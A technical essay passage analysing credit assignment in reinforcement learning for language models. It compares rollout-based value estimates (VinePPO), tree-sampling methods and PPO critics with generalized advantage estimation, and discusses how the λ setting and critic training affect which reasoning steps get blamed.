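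To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts from each prefix and treated the result as the true value. VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of that value for 70–90% of prefixes. With nine rollouts, an estimate can't be that close when the true value is 0.5, because the nearest possible results, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than 0.05. The accurate estimates must therefore come mostly from prefixes with values near 0 or 1, where almost all rollouts have the same outcome. Errors also shrank towards the end of a response, when the outcome was largely settled.

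### What the rollouts cost

The running example has five prefixes that need rollouts, so $K=9$ means 45 continuations for one response. Continuations from later prefixes are shorter. If the steps are equally long, the 45 continuations contain as much text as 27 full responses. A response with $n$ equal steps needs

$$K\cdot\frac{n+1}{2}$$

times its own length in extra text. If steps stay the same size, doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of restarts and the length of a typical continuation, so the total cost grows roughly with the square of the length. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, give this as the reason why VinePPO is hard to scale.

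A response of 23,000 tokens, the DeepSeek-R1 average mentioned earlier, would have 230 restart points if divided into 100-token steps, and would require about 24 million tokens of rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues report generating up to 30,000 tokens per second with their 7B model on eight H100 processors. At that speed, scoring one response would take 13 minutes, and one training iteration of 512 responses would take nearly five days. Speed could vary between systems, but not by enough to make the original method practical at that length.

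### Where the estimates go blind

When the value of a prefix is close to zero, nearly every rollout fails and the estimated differences between steps disappear. Suppose a step cuts the chance of success by nine tenths, from 0.05 to 0.005. With nine rollouts from each prefix, before and after the step, all 18 fail about 60% of the time, and the step's estimated advantage is then exactly 0. It would take about 104 rollouts per prefix for this drop to reach two standard errors. VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the loss, so in those cases the model learns nothing from the mistake.

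A run of failures is also weaker evidence of a low value than it seems. When all nine rollouts fail, the standard error formula gives 0, but a true value as high as 0.28 is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level. In the running example, the value after step 3 is 0.10, so all nine rollouts from that point fail 39% of the time. Step 4 doesn't change the value, but its estimated change is exactly zero only a third of the time. Otherwise, step 4 gets credit or blame because one set of rollouts happened to contain more successes than the other.

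On very hard problems, VinePPO has more chances than a group baseline to produce a correct solution. If the success rate is 0.01, all eight responses in a group fail 92% of the time. If each response has five prefixes with nine rollouts each, and every prefix has the same low value, at least one of the 360 rollouts succeeds about 97% of the time. But VinePPO doesn't train on rollouts, so it discards the correct solution. A lone success only gives an advantage of +0.11 to the last step of the prefix it started from and −0.11 to the next step.

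The same problem occurs near a value of 1, where nearly every rollout succeeds. It matters less there because the model can recover from almost any error.

### Restarting from text and restarting from memory

In Matteson's tests, described in the first section, re-feeding a prefix restored the model's earlier state only approximately, whereas the calculations so far assume it does so exactly. As a model writes, the software caches intermediate results for every token. Re-feeding the text recomputes those results in larger blocks and alongside different requests, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so the results differ very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the rollout may then differ too.

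Even two identical runs from the cache often gave a token's credit different signs, and re-feeding the text made this more frequent. Using more rollouts did not reliably reduce the increase, which on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 19 percentage points with 4 rollouts, 25 with 8 and 14 with 16. Some of the increase comes from how the test counts tokens, because it includes any token that had non-zero credit in at least one run, cached or re-fed. Counting only tokens with non-zero credit in the first cached run lowers the range of increases across all models and settings from 14–28 points to 7–21.

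I think this matters less for VinePPO than the headline figures suggest. Its rollouts are already random, so a rounding difference that changes one mostly acts like drawing a new random sample, which the standard errors above already account for. A systematic shift in the success rate would harm the estimates, but Matteson found none. The average difference in credit was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.006.

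The effect is more serious for identifying particular tokens. Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value. Of the tokens selected in either of two identical runs from the cache, 84% were selected in both. When one of the runs used re-fed text, the share fell to 68%. In every disagreement, at least one estimate was within one rollout of the threshold. Matteson tested only tokens about which the model was unsure, so the rates for typical tokens are probably lower.

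One remedy is to use software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batching, though it runs somewhat slower. The other is to restart from the cache. Some training systems may already do this without their users' knowledge, because the software reuses a stored prefix if it is still in memory. Zhang recommends that studies state which kind of restart they use and repeat some identical branches to measure the background noise.

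### Fewer restart points

The most direct way to use fewer rollouts is to score longer segments of text. In the running example, restarting only at the beginning and after step 2 takes 18 rollouts instead of 45. Steps 1 and 2 then share a change of +0.10, and steps 3 to 5 share −0.60. The segment containing the error in step 3 gets the negative score, but step 4 is blamed too. If the boundary falls after step 3 instead, the good step 2 shares a change of −0.40 with the error.

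*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places segment boundaries according to the model's uncertainty. It marks every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every fifth marked token. Restarting where the model is nearly certain of each next word would waste rollouts, because the value can hardly change there. In one of the paper's examples, the model multiplies a price by 600 trees when the problem says 24, and it was unsure at the digit 6.

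With nine rollouts per boundary, this version reached 56.7% on GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat the published VinePPO result and spent less time generating text. Ending a segment after every second marked token was only slightly better than ending it after every fifth, and ending it after every 100th was much worse. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, the method roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer segments. Assigning credit to very short segments seems to add little, at least on short solutions.

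But part of the gain over GRPO comes from a token mask. Guo and colleagues apply each segment's advantage only to its uncertain tokens and leave the others out of the update. Adding this mask to GRPO, without step-level credit or extra rollouts, raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, which is most of the full method's 11-point gain. Segment credit without the mask scored 55.0%. Segment credit therefore adds 9.3 points when neither method uses the mask and 3.1 points when both do.

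The mask also relies on the model being uncertain when it makes an error. If the model drops the minus sign in step 3 with 95% confidence, the segment still gets a large negative advantage, but the update applies it to the uncertain tokens nearby and skips the incorrect token.

### Trees that reuse their rollouts

VinePPO discards its rollouts after counting the successes, while a tree method also trains on them. For longer responses, Guo and colleagues have the model write six openings of 600 tokens, continue each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finish each of those in six ways, for 216 responses per problem. A segment's value is the average value of its continuations, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the six segments that share its starting point.

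If every response is 2,000 tokens long, the tree contains 198,000 tokens, while 216 separate responses would contain 432,000. This saving makes credit assignment coarser, because everything after the first 1,200 tokens is one segment with a single advantage. That advantage is the response's reward of 1 or 0 minus the average reward of the six responses that share its first 1,200 tokens, so the last segment still uses a group baseline, but from a later prefix.

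Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way on MATH, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. In the first stage, the tree method stayed ahead of GRPO at equal training time. The final accuracy on 500 test problems depended heavily on how much the model could write:

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
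| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The tree method is far ahead under a tight length limit, but the difference shrinks to 0.8 points under a generous one. The model seems to have learned mainly to reach its answers in fewer words, which is useful but weaker evidence that better credit assignment taught it to solve harder problems. The GRPO run also lacked the mask, so even the large differences reflect two changes. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of this comparison because they considered it impractical for long responses.

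TreePO, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, also grows a tree of responses with shared prefixes. It computes each shared segment once and subtracts a separate average at each depth of the tree.

### Branching where the model is unsure

TreeRL chooses its branching points after the model has written six full responses to a problem. In each response, it finds the two tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, ignoring those near the end, and samples two new continuations from just before each. This produces 30 responses in total. In a test on 500 olympiad-style problems, these took about 22,300 tokens per problem, compared with 19,900 for 16 separate responses. At least one response was correct for 56.9% of the problems, compared with 52.4% for separate responses and 54.8% when the branching points were random.

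The value $V(s)$ of a stretch of text is the share of the responses passing through it that are correct. Hou and colleagues compare it with both the whole tree and the preceding stretch:

$$R(s) = \frac{\big[V(s)-V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s)-V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The divisor stops shared openings from dominating the update, and $n(s)$ in it is the number of responses that pass through the stretch. With the true values of the running example and no divisor, step 3 gets −0.90, and step 4 gets −0.40 even though it changed nothing. This happens because the first bracket compares each step with the start of the problem and so carries earlier damage forward, much as a group baseline does. This carried-over part cancels on average over many responses.

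The branching rule also slightly distorts the values. It picks places where the model happened to write an unlikely token, then counts the original response along with the two new ones. A token the model would choose 5% of the time therefore accounts for at least a third of the estimate.

Qwen-2.5-14B averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks when trained with TreeRL, compared with 41.6% when trained on 16 separate responses per problem. The gains with two other models were 2.1 and 1.3 points. Both methods generated similar amounts of text, but TreeRL trained on 30 responses per problem instead of 16. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 responses from each tree, the average fell to about 41.3%, slightly below the result with separate responses. Removing the comparison with the preceding stretch lowered the average by 1.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more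 responses to train on for the same amount of generated text, and a smaller part from credit for individual steps. Sampling also took about twice as long with TreeRL, because the second round of writing can't start until the first has finished.

### Using the branches a group already has

The cheapest design adds no rollouts. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, sample an ordinary group of responses and merge any identical openings into a tree. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the responses that share it. Their algorithm, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to the usual group advantage:

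$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \bar r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\sigma_r}$$

Where no responses diverge, the value stays the same and the formula reduces to GRPO. GRPO already scores shared openings implicitly, according to the proof described in the previous section. TEMPO makes those scores explicit and puts extra weight on the token where responses diverge.

That token may not be the one that matters. In the earlier group of eight, three responses share steps 1 and 2, and two of those three succeed, so the shared prefix has a value of 2/3. When the failing response diverges from the other two at the first word of step 3, its value falls to 0, so that word gets an advantage of −2.33 and every later token gets −1. If the model drops the minus sign ten words later, the larger penalty goes to a harmless word. A group of $G$ responses also has at most $G-1$ branching points, however long the responses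 are.

The reported gains are still good. With six responses per problem, TEMPO raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH to 91.0%, versus 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO. On the same hardware, it reached GRPO's best accuracy about 1.4 times faster, and about 1.6 times faster on a set of medical questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the main results show a gain of 4.6 points over GRPO on MATH, but a separate experiment with groups of 3 to 9 responses found gains of only 0.5 to 2 points. The smaller gains seem a safer estimate of what a few shared openings can add.

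### Responses of many thousands of tokens

Tran and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, as VinePPO did. Guo and colleagues trained with up to about 4,000 tokens, and TreeRL allowed 8,192. These limits are all well below DeepSeek-R1's average of 23,000 tokens.

The designs that use less compute would still run at that length, but they would assign credit more coarsely. TreeRL's two branching points would divide a 23,000-token response into three stretches averaging more than 7,000 tokens. The tree of 600-token segments would assign a single number to the last 21,800 tokens unless it used longer segments or more levels. Each new level with six branches multiplies the number of responses by six, so a fourth level would require 1,296 responses to one problem.

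## How PPO's critic divides blame between steps

PPO needs no extra rollouts, because its critic predicts the value of every prefix. One pass over a finished response gives a prediction at each token, even if the response is 23,000 tokens long. PPO then combines these predictions into advantages with a formula that has an adjustable setting, λ. This setting matters as much as the critic's accuracy. At λ = 1, PPO penalizes sound early steps about as much as the error that follows them, even with a perfect critic.

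### How the critic learns

Developers usually build the critic from a copy of the language model, replacing the output layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that gives a single number. If they have a reward model (a network already trained to score whole responses), they often copy that instead.

The critic then learns by regression. For a response with $T$ tokens and reward $R$, Kazemnejad and colleagues give the loss as

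$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction for prefix $s_t$. The target is the final reward at every token. In the running example, the critic therefore gets a target of 0 at all five prefixes, although their true values range from 0.10 to 0.60.

This still teaches the critic the right value on average, because squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the targets, and a prefix's value is the mean reward over everything the model might write after it. But a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the critic can learn that a dropped minus sign lowers the chance of success only by generalising from other responses with similar mistakes.

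### From predictions to advantages

PPO computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It starts from the change in predicted value at each token, plus any reward that arrives there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

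The predicted value after the last token counts as 0, so the last change is the reward minus the last prediction. The advantage of a token is its own change plus all later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per token:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The general formula also has a discount factor γ, which is normally 1 for language models. At λ = 0, only the token's own change counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the prediction just before the token. For values in between, the advantage uses some of what happens after the token and depends on the critic's predictions for the rest.

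PPO uses these advantages to update the language model, which researchers call the actor to distinguish it from the critic. It limits how far one batch of responses can change the actor. With the usual setting, a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by 20%. This limit doesn't affect which tokens get the blame.

### Lambda decides who is blamed

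Suppose the critic predicts the true values for the five-step response exactly. The table shows the advantage of the last token in each step, assuming the step's whole change in value happens at that token.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| λ = 0.95, one token per step | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.59 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
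| λ = 0.95, 100 tokens per step | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| λ = 0 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0, the advantages are the value changes, and step 3 stands out. With λ = 1, steps 1 and 2 each get −0.50, though step 1 only restates the problem and step 2 chooses a promising approach. Step 3, which drops the minus sign, gets only slightly more blame, at −0.60. A group baseline gives every step −0.50, so the perfect critic helps mainly after the error. It gives steps 4 and 5 −0.10 because the response had almost certainly failed by then.

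At λ = 1, the value changes can still be recovered by subtracting neighbouring advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that a token's advantage minus the next token's advantage equals the change in predicted value between them. In the table, step 3's advantage minus step 4's is −0.60 − (−0.10) = −0.50, which is the drop in value. These differences could be used to find the damaging step, but the actor's update multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage itself.

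The two middle rows use the same λ and critic, but they differ because λ shrinks the weights with each token, not each step. At λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens later is weighted by $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The blame for step 3 therefore reaches step 1 almost undiminished when steps are one token long, but hardly any of it does when they are 100 tokens long.

Within a long step, the blame still spreads backwards over a short distance. A token 14 tokens before the missing minus sign gets about half of the blame, and one 60 tokens before it gets less than 5%. Tokens after the mistake get none, because the formula for each token includes only the change at that token and later ones. Schulman and colleagues describe the reach of λ as roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens when γ is 1, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99.

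### Why λ = 1 is still right on average

Step 2 gets −0.50 in this response, but its average over many responses is the correct +0.10, as it is with the group baseline. The average is also correct for step 3. It gets +0.40 in the 10% of responses containing it that succeed and −0.60 in the 90% that fail, for an average of −0.50.

If the critic is perfect, later changes in value average to zero whatever the current token is, so including them adds noise but no information. At λ = 0, the perfect critic gives step 2 an advantage of exactly +0.10 in every response. At λ = 1, step 2 gets the same advantages as it does from the group baseline, so it again takes about 100 responses to distinguish its average from zero.

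Schulman and colleagues prove that at λ = 1 the gradient estimate is unbiased, however inaccurate the critic is. The only critic prediction left in the advantage formula is the one made before the token. That prediction can't depend on which token the model chooses next, so any error in it drops out of the expected gradient, as it would with an ordinary baseline.

At λ = 0 the prediction after the token also matters, and its error does depend on the choice of token. Writing $e(s)$ for the critic's error at a prefix, the estimated advantage is the true value change plus

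$$e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$$

The second term drops out on average, but the first remains. Suppose the critic doesn't respond to the missing minus sign and keeps predicting 0.60 until the end of the response:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
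| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

With λ = 0, step 5 gets all the blame, though it only states the answer, and step 3 gets none. Sampling more responses won't help, because the critic makes the same error every time. With λ = 1, step 3's average advantage is still 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

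For values of λ in between, the error that survives is a weighted average of the critic's errors at the prefixes ahead:

$$(1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \cdots\big]$$

A moderate λ therefore still works when the critic reacts slightly late. If the critic's prediction falls 10 tokens after the faulty token, λ = 0 gives that token no blame, but λ = 0.95 gives it about 60% of the drop. If the prediction takes several hundred tokens to fall, the faulty token gets little or no blame under either setting.

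In Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually gave the best results, while λ = 0 performed poorly. Those tasks gave a reward at every timestep, so a robot could learn a lot from the next 20 steps, unlike a language model whose only reward comes at the end.

### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

Many developers carried λ = 0.95 over from robotics and games. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this setting to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long chains of reasoning. The model's responses became much shorter at the start of training, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. The researchers trace the collapse to two faults in the critic.

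One fault arises when the critic starts as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to give lower scores to text that stops early because that text is unfinished. As a critic, it therefore predicts rising values as a response continues, even if the chance of success hasn't changed, and each rise makes the latest token look good. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens got more positive advantages, and argue that this bias made the model write shorter responses.

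That explanation seems incomplete. At λ = 0.95 the sum covers only about 20 tokens, so a steady rise of 0.001 per token would add about 0.02 to almost every advantage, early or late. Early tokens would benefit more only if the predictions rose faster near the beginning or the final reward lowered the last few tokens' advantages, and either is plausible.

The other fault is in how the critic is trained. The loss given earlier uses the final reward as its target, but many implementations use the estimated advantage plus the critic's current prediction. The two targets are equal at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the second target for a token 100 places from the end, and about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000 places. The rest of that target consists of the critic's own predictions for later tokens.

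Information about the reward then moves backwards in stages. The critic first learns to predict success at the last 20 or so tokens, and those predictions become targets for the tokens before them. A response of 10,000 tokens contains about 500 stretches of this length, and any error in one affects the targets for the stretch before it. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance, which may be why the choice received little attention.

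### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy for each fault and call the combination VC-PPO. For value pretraining, they freeze the actor before reinforcement learning starts, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the final rewards until its predictions fit well. During reinforcement learning, they use a lambda of 1 for the critic's targets, so that the reward reaches every token at full strength, and a separate lambda of 0.95 for the actor's advantages, to reduce noise. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

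They also argue that the actor can use any critic without additional bias. This is true of the critic's prediction before a token, but at λ = 0.95 the formula also includes predictions for later tokens, and their errors remain. Using separate lambdas for the actor and critic gives the critic better targets, but the actor still depends on the critic's accuracy.

A largely overlapping team at ByteDance extended the method. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, keep both remedies and adjust the actor's λ to the response length $l$:

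$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This makes the reach 5% of the response. A response of 400 tokens gets λ = 0.95, and one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.998, which reaches 500 tokens. VAPO also adds several changes unrelated to the critic, such as extra training on correct responses. Both papers report accuracy on AIME problems after removing individual parts:

| | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
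| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11% |
| Full method without separate lambdas | 29.4% | 33% |
| Full method without length-adjusted λ | – | 45% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |
| Group baseline for comparison | 35.8% (GRPO) | 50% (DAPO) |

Value pretraining matters most. Without it, VAPO collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO. The length of pretraining also mattered. In VC-PPO, accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

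Removing VAPO's seven changes one at a time lowers its score by 5 to 49 points. These drops total 123 points, but the full method scores only 55 points higher than ordinary PPO. The changes evidently depend on each other, so the 49-point drop from removing value pretraining doesn't mean that value pretraining would add 49 points by itself. The critic also doesn't account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. Without the extra training on correct responses, VAPO scored 54%, only 4 points above DAPO.

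In VC-PPO, Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's λ at 1 and tested four values for the actor. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The method without separate lambdas also scored 29.4%, and two of its other three reported scores match too, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the 12-point loss without separate lambdas measures the noise from the actor's λ rather than the damage from weak reward signals in the critic's training. The *VAPO* paper attributes its own 27-point loss to those weak signals, so it is better evidence of the damage.

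Setting λ = 1 is noisy on long responses because the luck of the final answer affects the gradients of thousands of tokens at once, even though the noise in a single advantage doesn't grow with length when rewards are 0 or 1. A smaller λ keeps that luck from affecting most of the response.

Even with VAPO's length adjustment, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.005% for a token halfway through a long response. The actor's training signal for that token comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions over the next 5% of the response. The good results suggest that these changes contain useful information, but they don't show that the critic can locate individual errors, since averages over many tokens might be enough to improve the model.

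The advantage over ordinary PPO hasn't held up in every setting. Wang and colleagues trained two smaller models on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and averaged their scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| | PPO | VAPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 32.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% |

The version of PPO in this comparison trained its critic directly on final rewards, so it avoided the weak training signal that VAPO's separate lambdas fix. VAPO was also a baseline for a competing method, and its settings may have suited the original 32-billion-parameter model better. Still, VAPO's changes seem to fix particular faults in PPO more than they give critics a general advantage over group baselines.

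### Testing the critic against rollouts

A model can improve even if its critic is inaccurate on individual steps. To measure the critic's accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared its step values with the same 256-rollout reference values they used to check VinePPO. These reference values have a standard error of at most 0.03. The main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

By the usual measure, the critic had trained well. Explained variance compares the squared errors of the predictions $\hat v_i$ with the spread of the reference values $v_i$ around their mean $\bar v$:

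$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across the models and datasets.

Individual predictions were less reliable. The share within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose gradually to 65%. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost always failed, and low values to prefixes from which it almost always succeeded.

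To test whether the critic could compare steps, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the one with the highest reference value. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, about 20%, for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of the five steps must have been almost equally good, which makes the test hard for any method, but VinePPO's rollout estimates identified the best step with consistently high accuracy.

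### Good at problems, poor at steps

A critic can have high explained variance and still fail to rank steps, because most of the variation in value may come from differences in problem difficulty. Suppose half of the prefixes come from easy problems and have values of 0.70 or 1.00, equally often. The other half come from hard problems and have values of 0 or 0.30, equally often. A critic that predicts 0.85 for every prefix of an easy problem and 0.15 for every prefix of a hard one, regardless of what the model has written, has an explained variance of 0.84, which is within the range that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured.

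The test with five next steps removes this advantage because all five belong to the same problem. The imaginary critic gives them identical predictions, so it does no better than chance. Real critics surely use some of the response, but the example shows that explained variance is weak evidence of how well a critic assigns credit to steps. Yuan and colleagues treat explained variance as one sign that value pretraining is complete, so a critic could pass that check without being able to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

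If such a critic predicted 0.50 for every prefix in the running example, λ = 1 would give all five steps −0.50. PPO would then assign the same credit as a centred group baseline, but would also need a second network. This may help explain why PPO and GRPO scored similarly in the tests by Wang and colleagues. With λ = 0, the same critic would give the first four steps zero credit and step 5 −0.50.

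Kazemnejad and colleagues searched for the best λ for PPO between 0.95 and 1 and found that 1 worked best, as one would expect if the critic's predictions were poor and the responses short. This complicates the previous section's comparison of PPO and VinePPO, because the two methods differ in two ways. VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with rollout estimates, and it uses one-step changes in value, as λ = 0 does. Its gains could therefore come from more accurate values, from blaming fewer sound steps, or from both. Training with rollout estimates at λ = 1 would separate the two effects.

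The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a response, whereas those of rollout estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble text from training, so the critic can rely on memorised patterns, while later steps vary more. Their experiments with sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, fit this explanation. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, but PPO didn't benefit and became unstable at the highest one, where responses varied most.

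These tests used responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Longer responses give the critic more unfamiliar text to judge, and many of their first errors come late. Wang and colleagues, who trained on responses up to eight times as long, found that the critic predicted the direction of value changes no better than chance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) likewise describes PPO's credit as fine-grained but noisy, and attributes the noise to making the critic produce a number without reasoning first.

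## Why critics miss changes in value within a response, and attempted repairs

Four studies from 2026 try to explain why critics judge steps poorly. They point to the critic's loss, the way it represents values, the lack of reasoning before each prediction, and the way developers start its training. Each study proposes a repair, and all four repairs raised benchmark scores. It is less clear that the scores rose because the critics judged steps better.

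### Flat predictions

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems. They compared the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 rollouts per point. The Monte Carlo values often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. During training, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions within each response became flatter.

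One cause they propose is the loss. Their critic has the same target at every token, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be its prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the mean of its predictions over the response. Each error $v_t - R$ is the sum of $v_t - \bar v$ and $\bar v - R$. When we square this sum and average over the response, the cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero:

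$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The first term depends only on how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss.

In the running example, a perfect critic predicts 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10 before the five steps, and the reward is 0. Its mean prediction is 0.36 and its loss is 0.130 + 0.046 = 0.176. A critic that predicts 0.36 throughout has a loss of only 0.130.

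The average loss is still smallest when the critic predicts each prefix's true value, so flat predictions aren't the best ones overall. Lowering all five predictions would fit this one failure, but 60% of the responses that begin with steps 1 and 2 succeed, and lower predictions there would fit those responses badly. The penalty can therefore explain flattening only together with limited data or training.

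The other proposed cause is that neighbouring tokens produce redundant gradients. The critic's last layer multiplies a hidden state $h_t$ by a vector of weights, and the gradient for those weights is $2(v_t-R)h_t$. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so their hidden states are nearly identical. The error $v_t - R$ also keeps the same sign throughout a response, as long as the predictions stay between 0 and 1. The gradients from neighbouring tokens therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the update mostly moves all the predictions up or down together. Li and colleagues confirmed that gradients became less alike as the distance between tokens increased.

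They also looked for flattening outside language models, in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. There they could compare the critic's predictions with the true chance of reaching the goal from each cell. When they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. The critic probably also had less experience of each cell in the larger grid, so the result could be due to undertraining as much as to either of the proposed causes.

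### Training the critic at three points

The repair, SP3O, applies the critic's loss at only three tokens in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth token at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the rule for updating the actor stays the same.

To measure changes within a response, Li and colleagues subtracted each response's mean before comparing the critic with the Monte Carlo values. SP3O reduced the mean squared error by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. SP3O trains the critic at these points, so the figures give little evidence about the tokens in between. The researchers also plotted the values along whole responses for six problems, and SP3O's predictions were closer to the Monte Carlo values in all six.

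Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 8.0 percentage points higher than with PPO for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. On six tests of general reasoning, the gains were 7.3 and 2.0 percentage points. Training on four or eight points also worked well, but with 16 or 64 the results fell back towards those of ordinary PPO.

Neither explanation accounts for the result with three randomly placed points, where accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO's 37.6% and far below SP3O's 45.6%. Random placement penalises just as few predictions and also keeps them well apart, since the closest two of three random points in a 4,000-token response are 500 tokens apart on average. Something about the fixed positions must matter, perhaps that they reliably cover the end of the response. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of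 repetitive output was 18.3% instead of 1.1%. The model trained with SP3O also wrote longer responses than the one trained with PPO, which may have separately improved its accuracy.

All these runs used λ = 1, so the critic's errors do not change the expected gradient. A more accurate critic can still reduce the noise in each batch and change which tokens reach PPO's limit on updates.

### Adding up evidence token by token

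Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic correctly predicts whether value rises or falls. They took responses from Qwen3-8B-Base at five stages of PPO training, ran 128 rollouts from each of nine evenly spaced points, and compared neighbouring points. The direction of change in the critic's predictions matched the rollouts 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last. When the model wrongly claimed in one response that $x = 0$ was the only solution, the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

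Their repair, Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, starts from Bayes' rule. Each new token is a piece of evidence about whether the response will succeed, and the rule multiplies the old odds of success by the likelihood ratio of that evidence:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\cdot\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The ratio compares how often the token appears in continuations that succeed and in continuations that fail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, where $\text{logit}\,V$ is the logarithm of the odds:

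$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) = \text{logit}\,V(s_t) + \log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The same formula works for whole steps:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
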